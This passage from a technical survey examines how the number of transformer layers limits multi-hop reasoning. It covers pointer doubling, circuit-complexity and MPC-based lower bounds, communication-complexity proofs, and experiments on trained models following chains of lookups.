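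Some automata need even fewer layers. Liu and colleagues found a two-layer solution for the corridor that works for any number of moves and cells. It finds the last time the robot was at a wall, because the moves before that no longer matter. More generally, a number of layers independent of *T* is enough for every automaton whose moves do not contain a group such as A5. Krohn and Rhodes proved that these automata can be broken down into counters and simple memory cells, each of which one layer can simulate. But the number of layers can grow as *n*² log₂ *n* for *n* states. For eight states that is already 192, leaving constants aside, while log₂ *T* is about 20 for a million moves. If an automaton's moves do contain such a group, a constant number of layers can't be enough unless TC0 equals NC1.

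The logarithmic construction uses different weights for each input length and omits residual connections, which add each layer's result to the existing vector. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) removes both restrictions. It proves that a single looped transformer can recognise any given regular language, a set of strings that some finite automaton can recognise, at every input length. The transformer repeats a block of eight layers ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ times on a text of *n* tokens, then applies nine more layers. Most of the block works out which positions have to combine their results in the current round. This requires dividing position numbers, and the proof includes a method for dividing small integers in seven layers.

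With separate weights for every layer, the same task takes 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 61 layers would therefore be enough for the A5 word problem on 16,384 moves, and a million moves would take 85 layers. A better method might need fewer.

### Graphs in which paths branch

In a graph, a node can have several outgoing links, so a jump of two steps may end at many different nodes. A single address can no longer describe such a jump. For these problems, Sanford and colleagues use massively parallel computation (MPC), a theoretical model of systems that process large amounts of data on many machines.

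In MPC, the input consists of *N* words, each about log *N* bits long. Each machine has a memory of *s* words, where *s* grows like *N*ᵟ for some δ below 1, so no machine can hold the whole input. In each round, a machine can compute anything from the contents of its own memory, then send up to *s* words to other machines and receive up to *s* words from them. Only the number of rounds counts toward an algorithm's complexity. In *Fast attention mechanisms*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) mention that sorting takes a constant number of rounds and graph connectivity takes about log *N*.

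A transformer has a similar structure, since its positions compute separately and then exchange information through attention. Sanford and colleagues prove that a transformer with *R* + 1 layers can carry out any deterministic *R*-round MPC procedure, if each position can compute any function of its own vector within a layer. The hard part is delivering the messages. In MPC the sender decides where a message goes, but in attention the receiving position collects values from others and gets only their weighted average. If five messages arrive together, the position has to recover all five from one average. The construction therefore writes several copies of each message into scattered places in the vector, so that enough of them don't overlap with copies of other messages.

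Because of these copies, the length of the vectors grows like *s*⁴ log *N*, so machines with a memory of *N*ᵟ words require vectors of length *N*⁴ᵟ log *N*. The theorem is useful only for δ below 1/4, because beyond that one vector could hold the entire input and a single MLP could compute the answer. Liu, Yu and colleagues cite a tighter version, in which the width has to exceed the machines' memory only by a factor that grows like an arbitrarily small power of *N*. The number of layers is then proportional to *R*, with a constant that may be larger than one. A converse theorem shows that MPC machines can simulate a transformer, using about *N*² machines, one for each pair of tokens.

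The connected components of a graph are the groups of nodes joined by paths. Sanford and colleagues combine their theorem with a known MPC algorithm to show that a transformer with O(log *D*) layers can find all the components if none has a diameter above *D*. The diameter is the largest number of links on a shortest path between two nodes. The transformer's vectors have length *N*ᵋ, where ε can be any fixed positive number. Unlike the vectors for the *k*-hop task, they grow with the input, but more slowly than the input if ε is small.

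Attention lets a position read directly from a node many links away once it has that node's address. Logarithmic depth would not be enough if information could travel only along the graph's links, as in standard graph neural networks. Sanford and colleagues cite a proof that, for a closely related problem, the depth of these networks must grow like a power of *N* unless they are very wide.

### More positions, but hardly any more layers

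Merrill and Sabharwal give a more explicit construction for checking whether a path leads from one node to another. The input lists, for every pair of nodes, whether a link connects them. After round ℓ, the position for the pair (*i*, *j*) holds the answer to whether a path of at most 2ˡ links leads from *i* to *j*. To extend this to twice the length, the transformer considers every possible midpoint *m*:

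$$\text{path}_{\ell+1}(i,j)\iff\text{for some }m:\ \text{path}_{\ell}(i,m)\ \text{and}\ \text{path}_{\ell}(m,j).$$

Each combination of *i*, *m* and *j* gets its own padding token, which checks whether both halves of the path exist, from *i* to *m* and from *m* to *j*. The position for (*i*, *j*) then attends to all the midpoints at once and registers a path if at least one of them works. Each round takes two layers, and the total for *n* nodes is 18 + 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ layers. The construction also works for one-way links, but some of its attention heads have to read later positions as well as earlier ones.

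Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 80 layers would be enough for 2.1 billion nodes. But their construction needs *n*³ padding tokens for *n* nodes, or about 10²⁸ in this case. With a million tokens in total, it can handle 99 nodes, for which 32 layers are enough. Current models using this construction would therefore run out of positions long before they ran out of layers.

Extra width can't replace the growth in depth. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that, if TC0 differs from NC1, a fixed-depth transformer can solve the A5 word problem or graph connectivity only if its vector length or number of padding tokens grows faster than every polynomial in *n*. The proof assumes that the weights are reasonably easy to compute for each *n*. Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers on the A5 problem and found a similar difference between adding layers and adding width.

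Doubling could also help transformers search graphs. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) constructs transformers that write out a search one move at a time. Before each move, the model checks whether any available branch leads to the target within a certain distance. With *k* layers, this look-ahead reaches 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ links for every *k* ≥ 3, so five layers reach five links and ten layers reach 129. Each position has to store which nodes are within reach, so the vectors grow in proportion to the number of nodes. The check gives only a yes or no for each branch, which, as Ma and Sojoudi point out, does not guarantee the shortest path or an exponentially faster search.

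### Can one layer do more than double a jump?

Doubling joins two stretches of a chain, but one layer can sometimes join three. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a task whose input lists links as pairs, such as 1→2 and 2→3, followed by a starting symbol. The first layer stores each pair in one position. In later layers, each position attends to all earlier positions that share a symbol with it and adds everything stored there to its own contents.

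How much one layer can join depends on the order of the pairs. In the order 1→2, 2→3, 3→4, the position with 2→3 can read the link before it in the chain, but the mask hides the link after it. The second layer therefore joins links two at a time. If the order is 1→2, 3→4, 2→3, the middle link comes last. Its position can attend to both neighbours in the same layer, and the stored stretch grows from one link to three. With a suitable order of all the pairs, this tripling can continue from layer to layer. Tian and colleagues conclude that the largest number of steps *S* for *L* layers satisfies

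$$2^{L-1}-1\ \le\ S\ \le\ \frac{3^{L-1}-1}{2}.$$

| Layers | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps possible in any order | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 |
| Steps possible in the best order | 4 | 13 | 40 | 121 |

The upper bound has a 2 in the denominator because the stretch around the starting symbol grows in both directions, and links that lead up to the start do not help find what follows it. The lower bound is higher than for the *k*-hop task, where three layers can follow two hops, because each symbol here has only one successor. Matching symbols is therefore enough to find the next stretch, whereas a letter in the *k*-hop task can occur many times and the model has to find the right occurrence.

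Tripling requires wide vectors, because each position stores all the symbols of its stretch instead of a single address. Tian and colleagues trained three-layer transformers on three-step chains and got 11.9% of the test answers right with vectors of length 128, 72.2% with 256 and 99.6% with 512. Accuracy fell to 46.1% on four-step chains, which the model should be able to follow only in some orders, and to 25.1% on five-step chains, which it should not be able to follow at all. The five-step result fits the upper bound but is weak evidence for it, since training can fail on problems that a model of that size could solve. The bound applies to transformers that pass on information by these matching rules, and other transformers might use different rules.

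In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025), Ye, Fu and colleagues reach a base of three in a different way, using a simplified transformer without a mask. Its input is a table of all the links in an undirected graph. Suppose that each node already has a list of the nodes within distance *m*. Two nodes get a positive attention score if their lists overlap, which happens when they are at most 2*m* links apart. Each node then receives the other's list, which extends another *m* links. One layer therefore turns *m* into 3*m*, and *L* layers can solve connectivity for diameters up to 3ᴸ. Ye and colleagues also prove that 3ᴸ is the exact limit for this type of transformer if its weights are not negative. The model's width grows in proportion to the number of nodes and doubles with every layer.

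Tripling the distance in each round, instead of doubling it, reduces the number of layers by a little over a third. Covering a distance of a million takes 13 rounds of tripling or 20 rounds of doubling. In both cases, the depth grows with the logarithm of the distance.

### What doubling needs

All the links have to be in the input. In the *k*-hop task, each link has its own place in the string, so the second layer can find every one-hop jump at once. A question about the birthplace of a singer's mother is different if the model has to recall the facts from its weights, because no position can look up the mother's birthplace until an earlier lookup has identified her. The model could instead look up the birthplaces of all possible mothers in parallel, but it would need somewhere to store them all.

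The positions also have to work in parallel and be able to read from wherever a jump ends. In Gemma 4 31B, only the ten global layers can follow a jump to a distant part of the text. If a local layer first copies the neighbouring letters, those ten layers could in principle make 512 hops, with the first making one hop and each of the other nine doubling the total. Recurrent layers have a different problem, because they write their summary before the model has determined which parts of the text a later jump will need. Sanford and colleagues prove that a purely recurrent network needs at least *k* layers for *k* hops unless its width grows at least in proportion to *N*/*k*⁶. For a million tokens and ten hops, *N*/*k*⁶ is only 1, so the result places little constraint on networks of practical size.

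Finally, the combination of two jumps must have a short description and take few layers to compute. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, if *b* layers can combine two items, and the grouping of the items does not affect the result, then a number of layers proportional to *b* log *n* can combine *n* of them. A jump along a chain is one address, and a series of robot moves is a row with four entries. For a program with 30 bits of memory, the row has an entry for each possible content of the memory, about a billion in total. Some programs have a shorter description. If every step only replaces bits with sums of other bits, keeping just the last binary digit of each sum, a 30-by-30 table of zeros and ones describes any number of steps. Without such a regularity, a transformer may have to carry out the steps one after another.

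## Can it be proved that fewer layers are not enough?

Pointer doubling makes *k* hops in about log₂ *k* layers, but a faster method might exist. If TC0 differs from NC1, a fixed number of layers is not enough for problems such as graph connectivity. The number of layers needed could still grow very slowly, for example like log log *n*, which is between four and five for a million tokens. Sanford and colleagues show that it must grow like log *k*, but they rely on a conjecture about MPC, the model of many machines with small memories that exchange messages in rounds. A few other theorems need no unproved assumption, but they apply only to particular tasks or to restricted kinds of transformer.

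### The one-versus-two-cycle conjecture

Suppose *N* links join *N* nodes into either one ring or two separate rings of *N*/2 nodes each. The links are scattered in no particular order over many machines, each with a memory of at most *N*ᵟ words for some δ below 1. According to the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, the machines need a number of rounds at least proportional to log *N* to determine whether there is one ring or two, even if there are polynomially many machines.

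The task is difficult because, in both cases, every small part of the graph is a chain of nodes with two links each. The machines can join links into stretches of two, four, eight and so on, which gives the answer after about log₂ *N* rounds. No known method needs fewer than order log *N* rounds. The memory limit is essential because a machine that could hold all the links would solve the problem by itself.

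### From layers to rounds

The conjecture applies to transformers because MPC machines can simulate them. Take a transformer with *N* tokens, vectors of length *m* and *H* heads, and suppose that *m*·*H* grows at most like *N*ᵟ. Machines with slightly more memory than that can carry out one layer as follows:

1. One machine for each token computes the token's query, key and value.
2. These vectors travel to *N*² further machines, one for each pair of tokens.
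3. Each of these machines computes the attention score for its pair.
4. The weighted values travel back to the token machines. Machines along the way add them up, so that each token machine receives only a few sums.

Sending the vectors takes several rounds, because each query has to reach *N* machines and no machine can send that much in one round. If *m*·*H* is *N*^(1/4) and each machine has a memory of *N*^(1/2) words, a machine can pass a vector on to about *N*^(1/4) others per round. Four rounds are then enough to reach all *N* machines, and the return trip takes about as long. A layer therefore takes roughly ten rounds, regardless of the text's length.

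A transformer with *L* layers therefore becomes an MPC procedure whose number of rounds is proportional to *L*. If the transformer could tell one ring from two in far fewer than log *N* layers, the machines could do it in far fewer than log *N* rounds, and the conjecture would be false.

### From rings to hops

To get a bound for the *k*-hop task, Sanford and colleagues translate the ring problem into a string. They write each link as a block of nine letters. The block for a link between nodes 2 and 3 looks like this, with an extra 2 at the end as the starting point:

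| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | ★ | 2 | † | 3 | 2 | † | 3 | ★ | – | 2 |

The last 2 before position 10 is at position 5, and a † follows it at position 6. The last † before position 6 is at position 3, and a 3 follows it. These two hops lead from node 2 to node 3. If the string ended on a 3 instead, the first hop would lead to the ★ at position 8 and the second to the 2 at position 2. The block therefore works in both directions, which matters because the walk's direction through a link is not known in advance.

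The 3 at position 4 has no earlier 3 in its block, so the next hop goes to the nearest earlier block that contains a 3. That block belongs to the other link at node 3. The walk continues around the ring in this way, taking two hops per link. It can only move left through the string, but the next link may come later in the list, so the string repeats the whole list *k*/2 times for a graph with *k* links. The last letter of the string is node 1.

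After *k* hops, the walk has passed *k*/2 links. This brings it back to node 1 if the graph consists of two rings with *k*/2 nodes each, but only to the node on the opposite side if there is a single ring. For *k* = 6, three links lead once around a triangle but only halfway around a hexagon. The answer to the *k*-hop task is therefore 1 if and only if there are two rings. Because the machines can write this string in a constant number of rounds, a shallow transformer for *k* hops would again contradict the conjecture.

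The resulting theorem assumes that *k* is even and grows like *N*^ξ for a constant ξ of at most 1/2. If *m*·*H* is at most proportional to *k*^(1−ε) for some constant ε between 0 and 1, every masked transformer that solves the *k*-hop task needs at least on the order of log *k* layers.

Both conditions come from the translation. The string has 9*k*²/2 + 1 letters, so *k* cannot grow faster than the square root of *N*. A string of a million letters has room for a ring of 470 nodes. The limit on width ensures that no machine in the simulation can hold the whole ring. For 470 nodes, the limit would require vectors of fewer than 470 entries even with a single head, far fewer than large language models have.

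The theorem also does not determine the constant factor. The conjecture does not specify one, and the simulation loses another factor of about ten. So the number of layers used by pointer doubling grows at the right rate for narrow transformers, but a method with a third as many layers would not contradict the theorem.

Sanford and colleagues prove a similar bound for graph connectivity. They make as many copies of the ring graph as fit into *N* links and join them all at one node. The combined graph is connected only if the original was a single ring. If components can have a diameter of up to *D*, where *D* is at least a fixed power of *N*, a transformer with *m*·*H* at most proportional to *D*^(1−ε) needs a number of layers at least proportional to log *D*. The number of layers in their construction grows at the same rate.

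### How secure is the conjecture?

*Improved Massively Parallel Shortest Path Computation* (October 2026) still relies on the conjecture, which it describes as widely believed, to rule out fast methods for computing distances in a graph. For machines with small memories, the fastest connectivity method the paper mentions takes a number of rounds proportional to log *D* + log log *n*. A constant number of rounds is enough in a mixed model that also allows memory almost as large as the number of nodes. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not affect the conjecture, which is about rounds, not total steps.

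The bound that can be proved without assumptions is much weaker. In each round, a machine receives at most *s* words, so after *r* rounds its contents can depend on about *s*ʳ words of the input. If *s* is *N*^(1/4), a machine needs at least four rounds before its answer can depend on all *N* words, and this bound does not grow with *N*.

*Simulations between Strongly Sublinear MPC and Node-Capacitated Clique* (2025) points out that proving the number of rounds must grow would separate P from NC1, which is an old open problem about circuits. A gate with two inputs depends on at most 2ᵗ gates *t* levels below it, so a machine with a memory of *N*^(1/4) words can evaluate about a quarter of log₂ *N* levels in one stage. A circuit with 10 log₂ *N* levels then takes about 40 stages, whatever *N* is. MPC can therefore solve every problem in NC1 in a constant number of rounds, so any problem that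 needs a growing number lies outside NC1. Counting the steps around a ring takes only logarithmic memory, so a proof of the conjecture would even separate L from NC1.

### One layer cannot compose two functions

Unconditional results come from communication complexity, which counts the bits that people must exchange if each knows only part of the input. It sets no limit on how much each person can compute. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) uses it to study questions like "What is the profession of John's mother?". The text first lists the mother of each of *n* people, then the profession of each of *n* possible mothers. Answering requires function composition, which means using the result of one lookup as the input to another.

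The proof divides the text among three people. Grace knows who everyone's mother is, Faye knows everyone's profession, and Xavier has to answer the question about John. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier one message, but they can't communicate with each other. Grace tells him that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know this, so she has to send the whole list of professions, which takes *n* log₂ *n* bits if there are *n* possible professions. If she sends fewer, at least two different lists produce the same message. These lists differ for at least one person, and if that person is John's mother, Xavier will give the wrong answer for one of the lists.

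An attention head has to work with messages of this kind. Its output at John's position is a fraction in which the contributions of the three parts of the text add up separately:

$$\mathbf{y}=\frac{\mathbf{F}+\mathbf{G}+\mathbf{X}}{F'+G'+X'}$$

Faye can compute her share from her own part of the text and the question, without Grace's list. The vector **F** has *d* entries and *F*′ is a single number, so at *p* bits per number she sends (*d* + 1)*p* bits for each head. One layer with *H* heads therefore fails if

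$$H(d+1)p<n\log_2 n.$$

A layer with 64 heads, vectors of length 128 in each head and 16-bit numbers passes on 132,096 bits. By the theorem, it cannot answer every such question correctly once each list has about 10,000 people. For 20,000 people and random lists, the theorem guarantees that it gets at least 17.9% of questions wrong. The guaranteed error rate never exceeds one third, though the actual rate may be higher.

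The proof hardly depends on Grace's list. Peng and colleagues note that, by the same argument, one layer can't reliably answer "Where was Einstein born?" from a long list of birthplaces if the answer has to appear at the last token. At that position, the model must identify the person in the question before it can look up the right entry. Small one-layer transformers also provably fail at a single hop of the *k*-hop task.

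The bound no longer applies with two layers. If each fact occupies one position, attention at John's position can retrieve Helen in the first layer and her profession in the second. The theorem therefore can't explain hallucinations such as a wrong birthday for Chopin's father in a model with dozens of layers, although Peng and colleagues present it as a possible cause of them. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also overstates what constant depth rules out, by including the addition of long numbers. Addition is in TC0, so the circuit theorem does not exclude it.

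### *L* layers cannot compose *L* functions

In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved the first unconditional bound for masked transformers with any constant number of layers. Their task is a chain of *L* lookups in *L* different tables. If the chain consisted only of pointers, doubling could solve it in about log₂ *L* layers. They prevent this by making most lookups depend on information at the very end of the text.

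One can think of this information as a list of colours. The text contains table *L*, then table *L* − 1 and so on down to table 1, followed by a starting point *i*₀ and the colours *w*₁ to *w*₍L−1₎. The lookup in table 1 uses only the starting point. Every later table has an entry for each combination of a colour and a possible previous result:

$$i_1=z_1(i_0),\qquad i_{\ell+1}=z_{\ell+1}(w_\ell,i_\ell)$$

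A position in table 2 would need the second colour to combine a lookup in table 2 with one in table 3, but the mask hides that colour. Its vector is also too small to store a result for every possible colour. The lookups therefore happen at the last position, which can attend to all the others. It finds the starting point in the first layer and makes one lookup in each later layer, so *L* lookups take *L* + 1 layers. Narrow models can make at most one lookup per layer on this task.

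Without the mask, the first layer could send the colours to every position, and doubling would then take at most 2 log₂ *L* + 1 layers. The same should be true of a masked transformer if the colours came at the beginning of the text. The difficulty therefore depends as much on the order of the information as on the length of the chain.

The proof that *L* layers are not enough assigns a player to each table, one to the starting point and one to the colours. In each layer, every player can receive messages from those whose parts come earlier in the text, limited to 2*Hdp* bits for each token the receiving player holds. The players with earlier parts learn nothing in return, because the mask hides the later text from them. Each table is much longer than the next one in the text, so no player can receive a full copy of a longer table. The argument then follows the players from layer to layer:

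1. After ℓ layers, there are still many possible versions of tables ℓ to *L* that have led to exactly the same messages to all players further along in the text. This holds for every choice of colours.
2. In the next layer, those players still can't tell apart the remaining versions of table ℓ. The messages they receive from the longer tables are therefore the same for all these versions, and they reveal only a little about the longer tables.
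3. The player with table ℓ also receives messages, but this table is so much shorter than the earlier ones that the messages can't describe them either. Many versions of tables ℓ + 1 to *L* remain, and the argument repeats.
4. After *L* layers, the last player has received the same messages for many versions of table *L*. At least two of them differ in an entry that some starting point and some colours would lead to. The player gives the same answer for both, and one of the answers is wrong.

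The theorem applies when *Hdp* is at most *n* to the power 1/16ᴸ, and *L* can grow up to roughly log log *n*. It does not cover wider models, which may be able to solve the task in *L* layers. With *L* + 1 layers, one head per layer and vectors whose length grows like a power of log *n* are enough. For every fixed *L*, adding one layer therefore removes the need for a width that grows like a power of *n*. This result is a depth hierarchy, in which each new layer lets narrow transformers solve a task that they could not solve before. Writing down the result of each lookup has a similar effect, since it lets a single layer solve the task.

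The exponent is so small that, for two layers and a million tokens, the limit on *Hdp* is 10^(6/256), or about 1.06 bits, less than a single number takes up. For one layer with 64 heads, vectors of length 128 and 16-bit numbers, the theorem would start to apply at about 10⁸² tokens, whereas the bound of Peng and colleagues applies to lists of about 10,000 people. The result of Chen and colleagues matters because it holds for any constant depth without an unproved assumption, but it does not limit any model of practical size.

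Stronger unconditional bounds are available for kinds of attention that need less computation. One kind replaces the softmax with a product of two features of length *m*′, so the model can compress all earlier tokens into a summary of fixed size. Sanford and colleagues prove that such a transformer needs at least *k* layers for *k* hops unless *m*·*m*′·*H*·*p* grows at least in proportion to *N*/*k*⁶. Their proof uses a known theorem about pointer chasing, in which several players hold different parts of a chain and speak in an unfavourable order. If their messages are short, each round takes them only one step along the chain. This argument does not apply to ordinary attention, because each position can read selectively from the full text instead of from a summary. A similar bound holds for models that combine a sliding window with occasional globally visible tokens. As with recurrent networks,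 models of practical size are usually wide enough that these bounds do not apply to them.

### Why stronger bounds are hard to prove

A bound for width *nᵋ* with the same ε at every constant depth would be much more useful than one whose exponent shrinks by a factor of 16 with each layer. For transformers without a mask, such a bound would imply circuit limits that theorists had long tried and failed to prove. Hahn suggested this connection in 2020, and Chen and colleagues worked out the details.

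They consider circuits made of symmetric gates, whose output depends only on how many of their inputs are on. Majority gates are symmetric, and so are parity gates, which check whether that number is odd. An attention head can collect and add up the inputs of such a gate, and a few more layers can look up the output for that sum. If a gate has too many inputs for one position, several positions compute partial sums and another head combines them. So a transformer with 6*L* layers can simulate any symmetric circuit of depth *L*. If the circuit has *s* wires, the transformer's width needs to grow only like (*s*/*n*)².

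A circuit of depth 3 with *n*^(1+ε/2) wires therefore fits into 18 layers of width about *nᵋ*. A proof that 18 such layers can't solve some problem would also prove that no circuit of this kind can solve it. When Chen and colleagues published their paper in December 2024, no useful bound was known for depth-3 symmetric circuits, even with only O(*n*) wires. A standard method for constant-depth circuits fixes most of the inputs at random, after which many AND and OR gates have a constant output. This method fails for parity gates because the parity of the remaining inputs is just as hard to predict as before.

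The known bounds for threshold circuits do not help either, because they only rule out circuits with up to slightly more than *n* wires. Rebuilding one attention layer as a circuit takes about *n*² wires, at least one for each pair of tokens. A problem could therefore be too hard for the circuits in these bounds and still be easy for one transformer layer.

The barrier applies to transformers whose weights may differ from position to position. If all positions share a small set of weights, some unconditional bounds are easy to prove. A narrow transformer of constant depth takes roughly *n*² steps, and a classical theorem shows that some problems need more. Chen and colleagues consider such bounds uninteresting because they would hold for any procedure with the same running time, so we learn nothing from them about depth or attention.

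Their own theorem avoids the barrier by using the mask, which the symmetric-circuit simulation cannot handle. The table compares this theorem's bound with the others. In the table, *m* is the length of the vectors in Sanford and colleagues' model, and ε is any constant between 0 and 1.

| Result | Assumption | Width for which it holds | Minimum depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5 word problem and graph connectivity (Merrill and Sabharwal) | TC0 ≠ NC1 | Polynomial in *n* | More than any constant |
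| *k* hops, with *k* a fixed power of *N* up to √*N* (Sanford and colleagues) | One-versus-two-cycle conjecture | *mH* up to order *k*^(1−ε) | Order of log *k* |
| Connectivity for diameter *D* ≥ *Nᵋ* (Sanford and colleagues) | One-versus-two-cycle conjecture | *mH* up to order *D*^(1−ε) | Order of log *D* |
| *k* hops with compressed attention (Sanford and colleagues) | None | *mm*′*Hp* below order *N*/*k*⁶ | *k* layers |
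| Composing two functions (Peng and colleagues) | None | *H*(*d*+1)*p* < *n* log₂ *n* | 2 layers |
| Composing *L* functions, with a mask (Chen and colleagues) | None | *Hdp* ≤ *n*^(1/16ᴸ) | *L* + 1 layers |

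## Do trained transformers follow longer chains when they have more layers?

The constructions for pointer doubling use weights chosen by hand, whereas real models get theirs from gradient descent, which adjusts random initial weights in small steps to reduce errors on the training examples. Training may never reach the weights in those constructions, or it may find a method that theorists did not think of.

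In small transformers trained to follow chains of lookups, the effect of extra layers depends on where the links are. If the links are in the input, each extra layer can double the length of chain the model can follow. If the model has to recall the links from its weights, it appears to look them up one after another, and it needs far more training examples for each additional link.

### Each extra layer doubles the number of hops

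Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers on the *k*-hop task. Each input had 100 tokens. The first gave the number of hops, from 0 to 16, and the other 99 were a random string of letters from an alphabet of four. The models had to give the answer for every position in the string. In the main experiment, each model saw 3.2 million new strings, so it could not succeed by memorising them. The narrower models had four heads per layer, vectors of length 128 and between 413,000 and 1.2 million parameters.

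| Layers | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest chain with few errors | 1 hop | 2 hops | 4 hops | 8 hops | 16 hops |

With three layers, the error stayed below 1% for one and two hops and rose quickly after that. The longest chain tested had sixteen hops, so six layers might handle more. The other limits fit the corrected formula, ⌈log₂ *k*⌉ + 2 layers, better than the published one, which rounds the logarithm down. Under the published formula, three layers should handle three hops, four layers seven, and five layers fifteen.

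The trained models also resemble the construction internally. For the six-layer model on a 16-hop problem, Sanford and colleagues plotted which positions one attention head in each layer attended to. The first-layer head attended to the preceding letter, as in the construction. The heads in layers 2 to 6 attended to positions one, one, two, three and eight hops ahead, compared with one, one, two, four and eight in the construction. These plots came from a single string, but measurements on ten strings also showed longer jumps in deeper layers. On the same problem, a four-layer model got 61% of the letters wrong, compared with about 75% for random guessing. Its second layer still made the one-hop jumps, but the heads in later layers followed no clear pattern.

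Extra width also helped, but it required more parameters than extra depth. Models with eight heads and vectors of length 256 performed about as well as narrower models with one more layer, but four wide layers have 3.2 million parameters and five narrow ones have only 1.0 million. Even the narrow vectors had more entries than the input had tokens, so a position could store much of the string and its MLP could do part of the search. This may explain why models did better than chance on chains that were too long for doubling. In language models, by contrast, inputs are usually much longer than the vectors.

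*Reproducing Recurrent Transformers* (2026) extended the task to 32 hops in strings of 256 letters, with feedback only on the final answer. Looped transformers clearly outperformed shallow ordinary ones, though each model was trained only once. In a counting task, more loops did not help the models count beyond the range they had trained on. Repeating layers therefore seems to help with repeated lookups, but not necessarily with every serial task.

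### Depth against width on the A5 word problem

Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on up to 100 million sequences from the A5 word problem, in which each move rearranges five objects. After every move, the model had to name the combined result so far. They then recorded the largest number of moves, *n*, at which the model was still right at least 95% of the time. One series of models had vectors of length 512 and between 6 and 24 layers. The other had 6 layers and vectors of length 128 to 1,024. For the best run at each setting, the relation to the number of layers *L* and the vector length *d* was close to

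$$L=4.8\log_2 n-15.8\qquad\text{and}\qquad n=7.2\log_2 d-41.7.$$

Doubling the length of the sequence thus takes about five more layers, while doubling the width adds only about seven moves. The fitted lines give these values:

| Layers, with vectors of length 512 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 23 | 55 | 132 | 313 |

| Vector length, with 6 layers | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
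|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 9 | 16 | 23 | 30 |

If the second line continued beyond the tested widths, a six-layer model would need vectors of about 11,000 entries to match a 12-layer model, and hundreds of trillions of entries to match a 24-layer model. This agrees with the theory, in which making up for missing layers takes a very large increase in width if TC0 differs from NC1.

The number of additional layers needed for each doubling is also close to the four in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, but the trained models needed fewer layers in total. For 313 moves, the construction takes 41 layers, while the fitted line gives 24. The construction has to work for every regular language and every length, whereas a trained model can use methods that suit short sequences, such as combining more than two moves at once.

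The fits use seven depths and four widths, with the best of three to eight runs for each, so a typical run may do worse. They also depend on the training schedule. Merrill and Sabharwal found that models failed to learn when training started with long sequences, so they began with two moves and kept doubling the length. They attribute this failure to errors at later positions, which add mostly noise to the training signal while a model still gets the early results wrong.

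### Math problems with written solutions

Depth can matter even if a model writes down its steps. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated school problems about quantities that depend on each other, such as the number of backpacks in a classroom. The sentences came in random order, and many of the quantities were irrelevant to the question. All calculations were modulo 23 to keep the arithmetic easy. The models learned to write out a solution one operation at a time.

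In the harder version, the models were trained on problems with at most 21 operations and tested on problems with up to 32. A 20-layer model with vectors of length 576 solved 87.4% of the 32-operation problems when the question came last. A four-layer model with vectors of length 1,920 solved 27.3%, even though it had about twice as many parameters. The benefit of adding layers shrank quickly. Among models of the smaller size, average accuracy over all tests rose from 72.2% with four layers to 90.3% with eight, but only to 94.0% with twenty.

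The models needed depth because the written solution leaves out the planning. Before writing the first step, a model has to determine which quantities the answer depends on, then which quantities those depend on, and so on. Ye, Xu and colleagues used probes, small classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's vectors, to test which layers could identify a quantity as necessary. The probes were accurate in early layers for the quantities closest to the question, but only in deeper layers for more distant ones, up to eight links away.

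They warn that this does not mean *t* steps of planning take *t* layers, since one layer might carry out several steps. Pointer doubling is possible in principle because all the links are in the problem text. The models also worked out many dependencies that no question had asked about, as doubling requires, but the experiment does not show whether they combined short jumps into longer ones.

### When the model has to recall the links

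*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) tests models on chains whose links are facts that the model has to store in its weights. The larger of its two datasets contains 500 invented people and 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". The people are divided into five tiers of 100, and every relation links a person to someone in the next tier. The training text includes all the individual facts and many questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", each followed directly by the answer. The test questions combine the same facts in new ways.

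A 12-layer transformer with vectors of length 768 could learn two, three and four hops, but the number of questions it had to see in training grew steeply. The table gives the smallest number tested that led to more than 80% correct answers:

| Hops | 250 people, 10 relations | 500 people, 20 relations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 80,000 | 2,000,000 |

The model got only 6.3% of the test questions right when trained on a million four-hop questions about the 500 people, but all of them right when trained on two million. More hops require more training questions mainly because the number of possible combinations of relations grows, from 400 for two hops to 160,000 for four. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, 20,000 four-hop questions were enough.

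They also varied the number of layers, using the smaller dataset and the amounts of data that had been enough for 12 layers:

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

The models needed three layers to exceed 90% accuracy on two-hop questions, four layers on three-hop questions and five layers on four-hop questions. Yao and colleagues conclude that the required depth grows linearly with the number of hops. These preliminary results cover too few hops to show this on their own, since pointer doubling would need three, four and four layers for the same questions. The linear pattern differs from pointer doubling only at four hops, where the four-layer model still answered 83% of the questions correctly.

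Better evidence comes from inside the 12-layer model trained on four hops. Probes could reliably identify all the people along the chain only at the last token before the answer. Yao and colleagues replaced individual layers' outputs at that token with those from a question in which one person in the chain was different. Changing the person after the first hop had the largest effect in layer 1. Changing the person after the second hop had an effect mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing later people had an effect mainly in still deeper layers, so the model looked up one person after another.

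### Why doubling does not help with recalled facts

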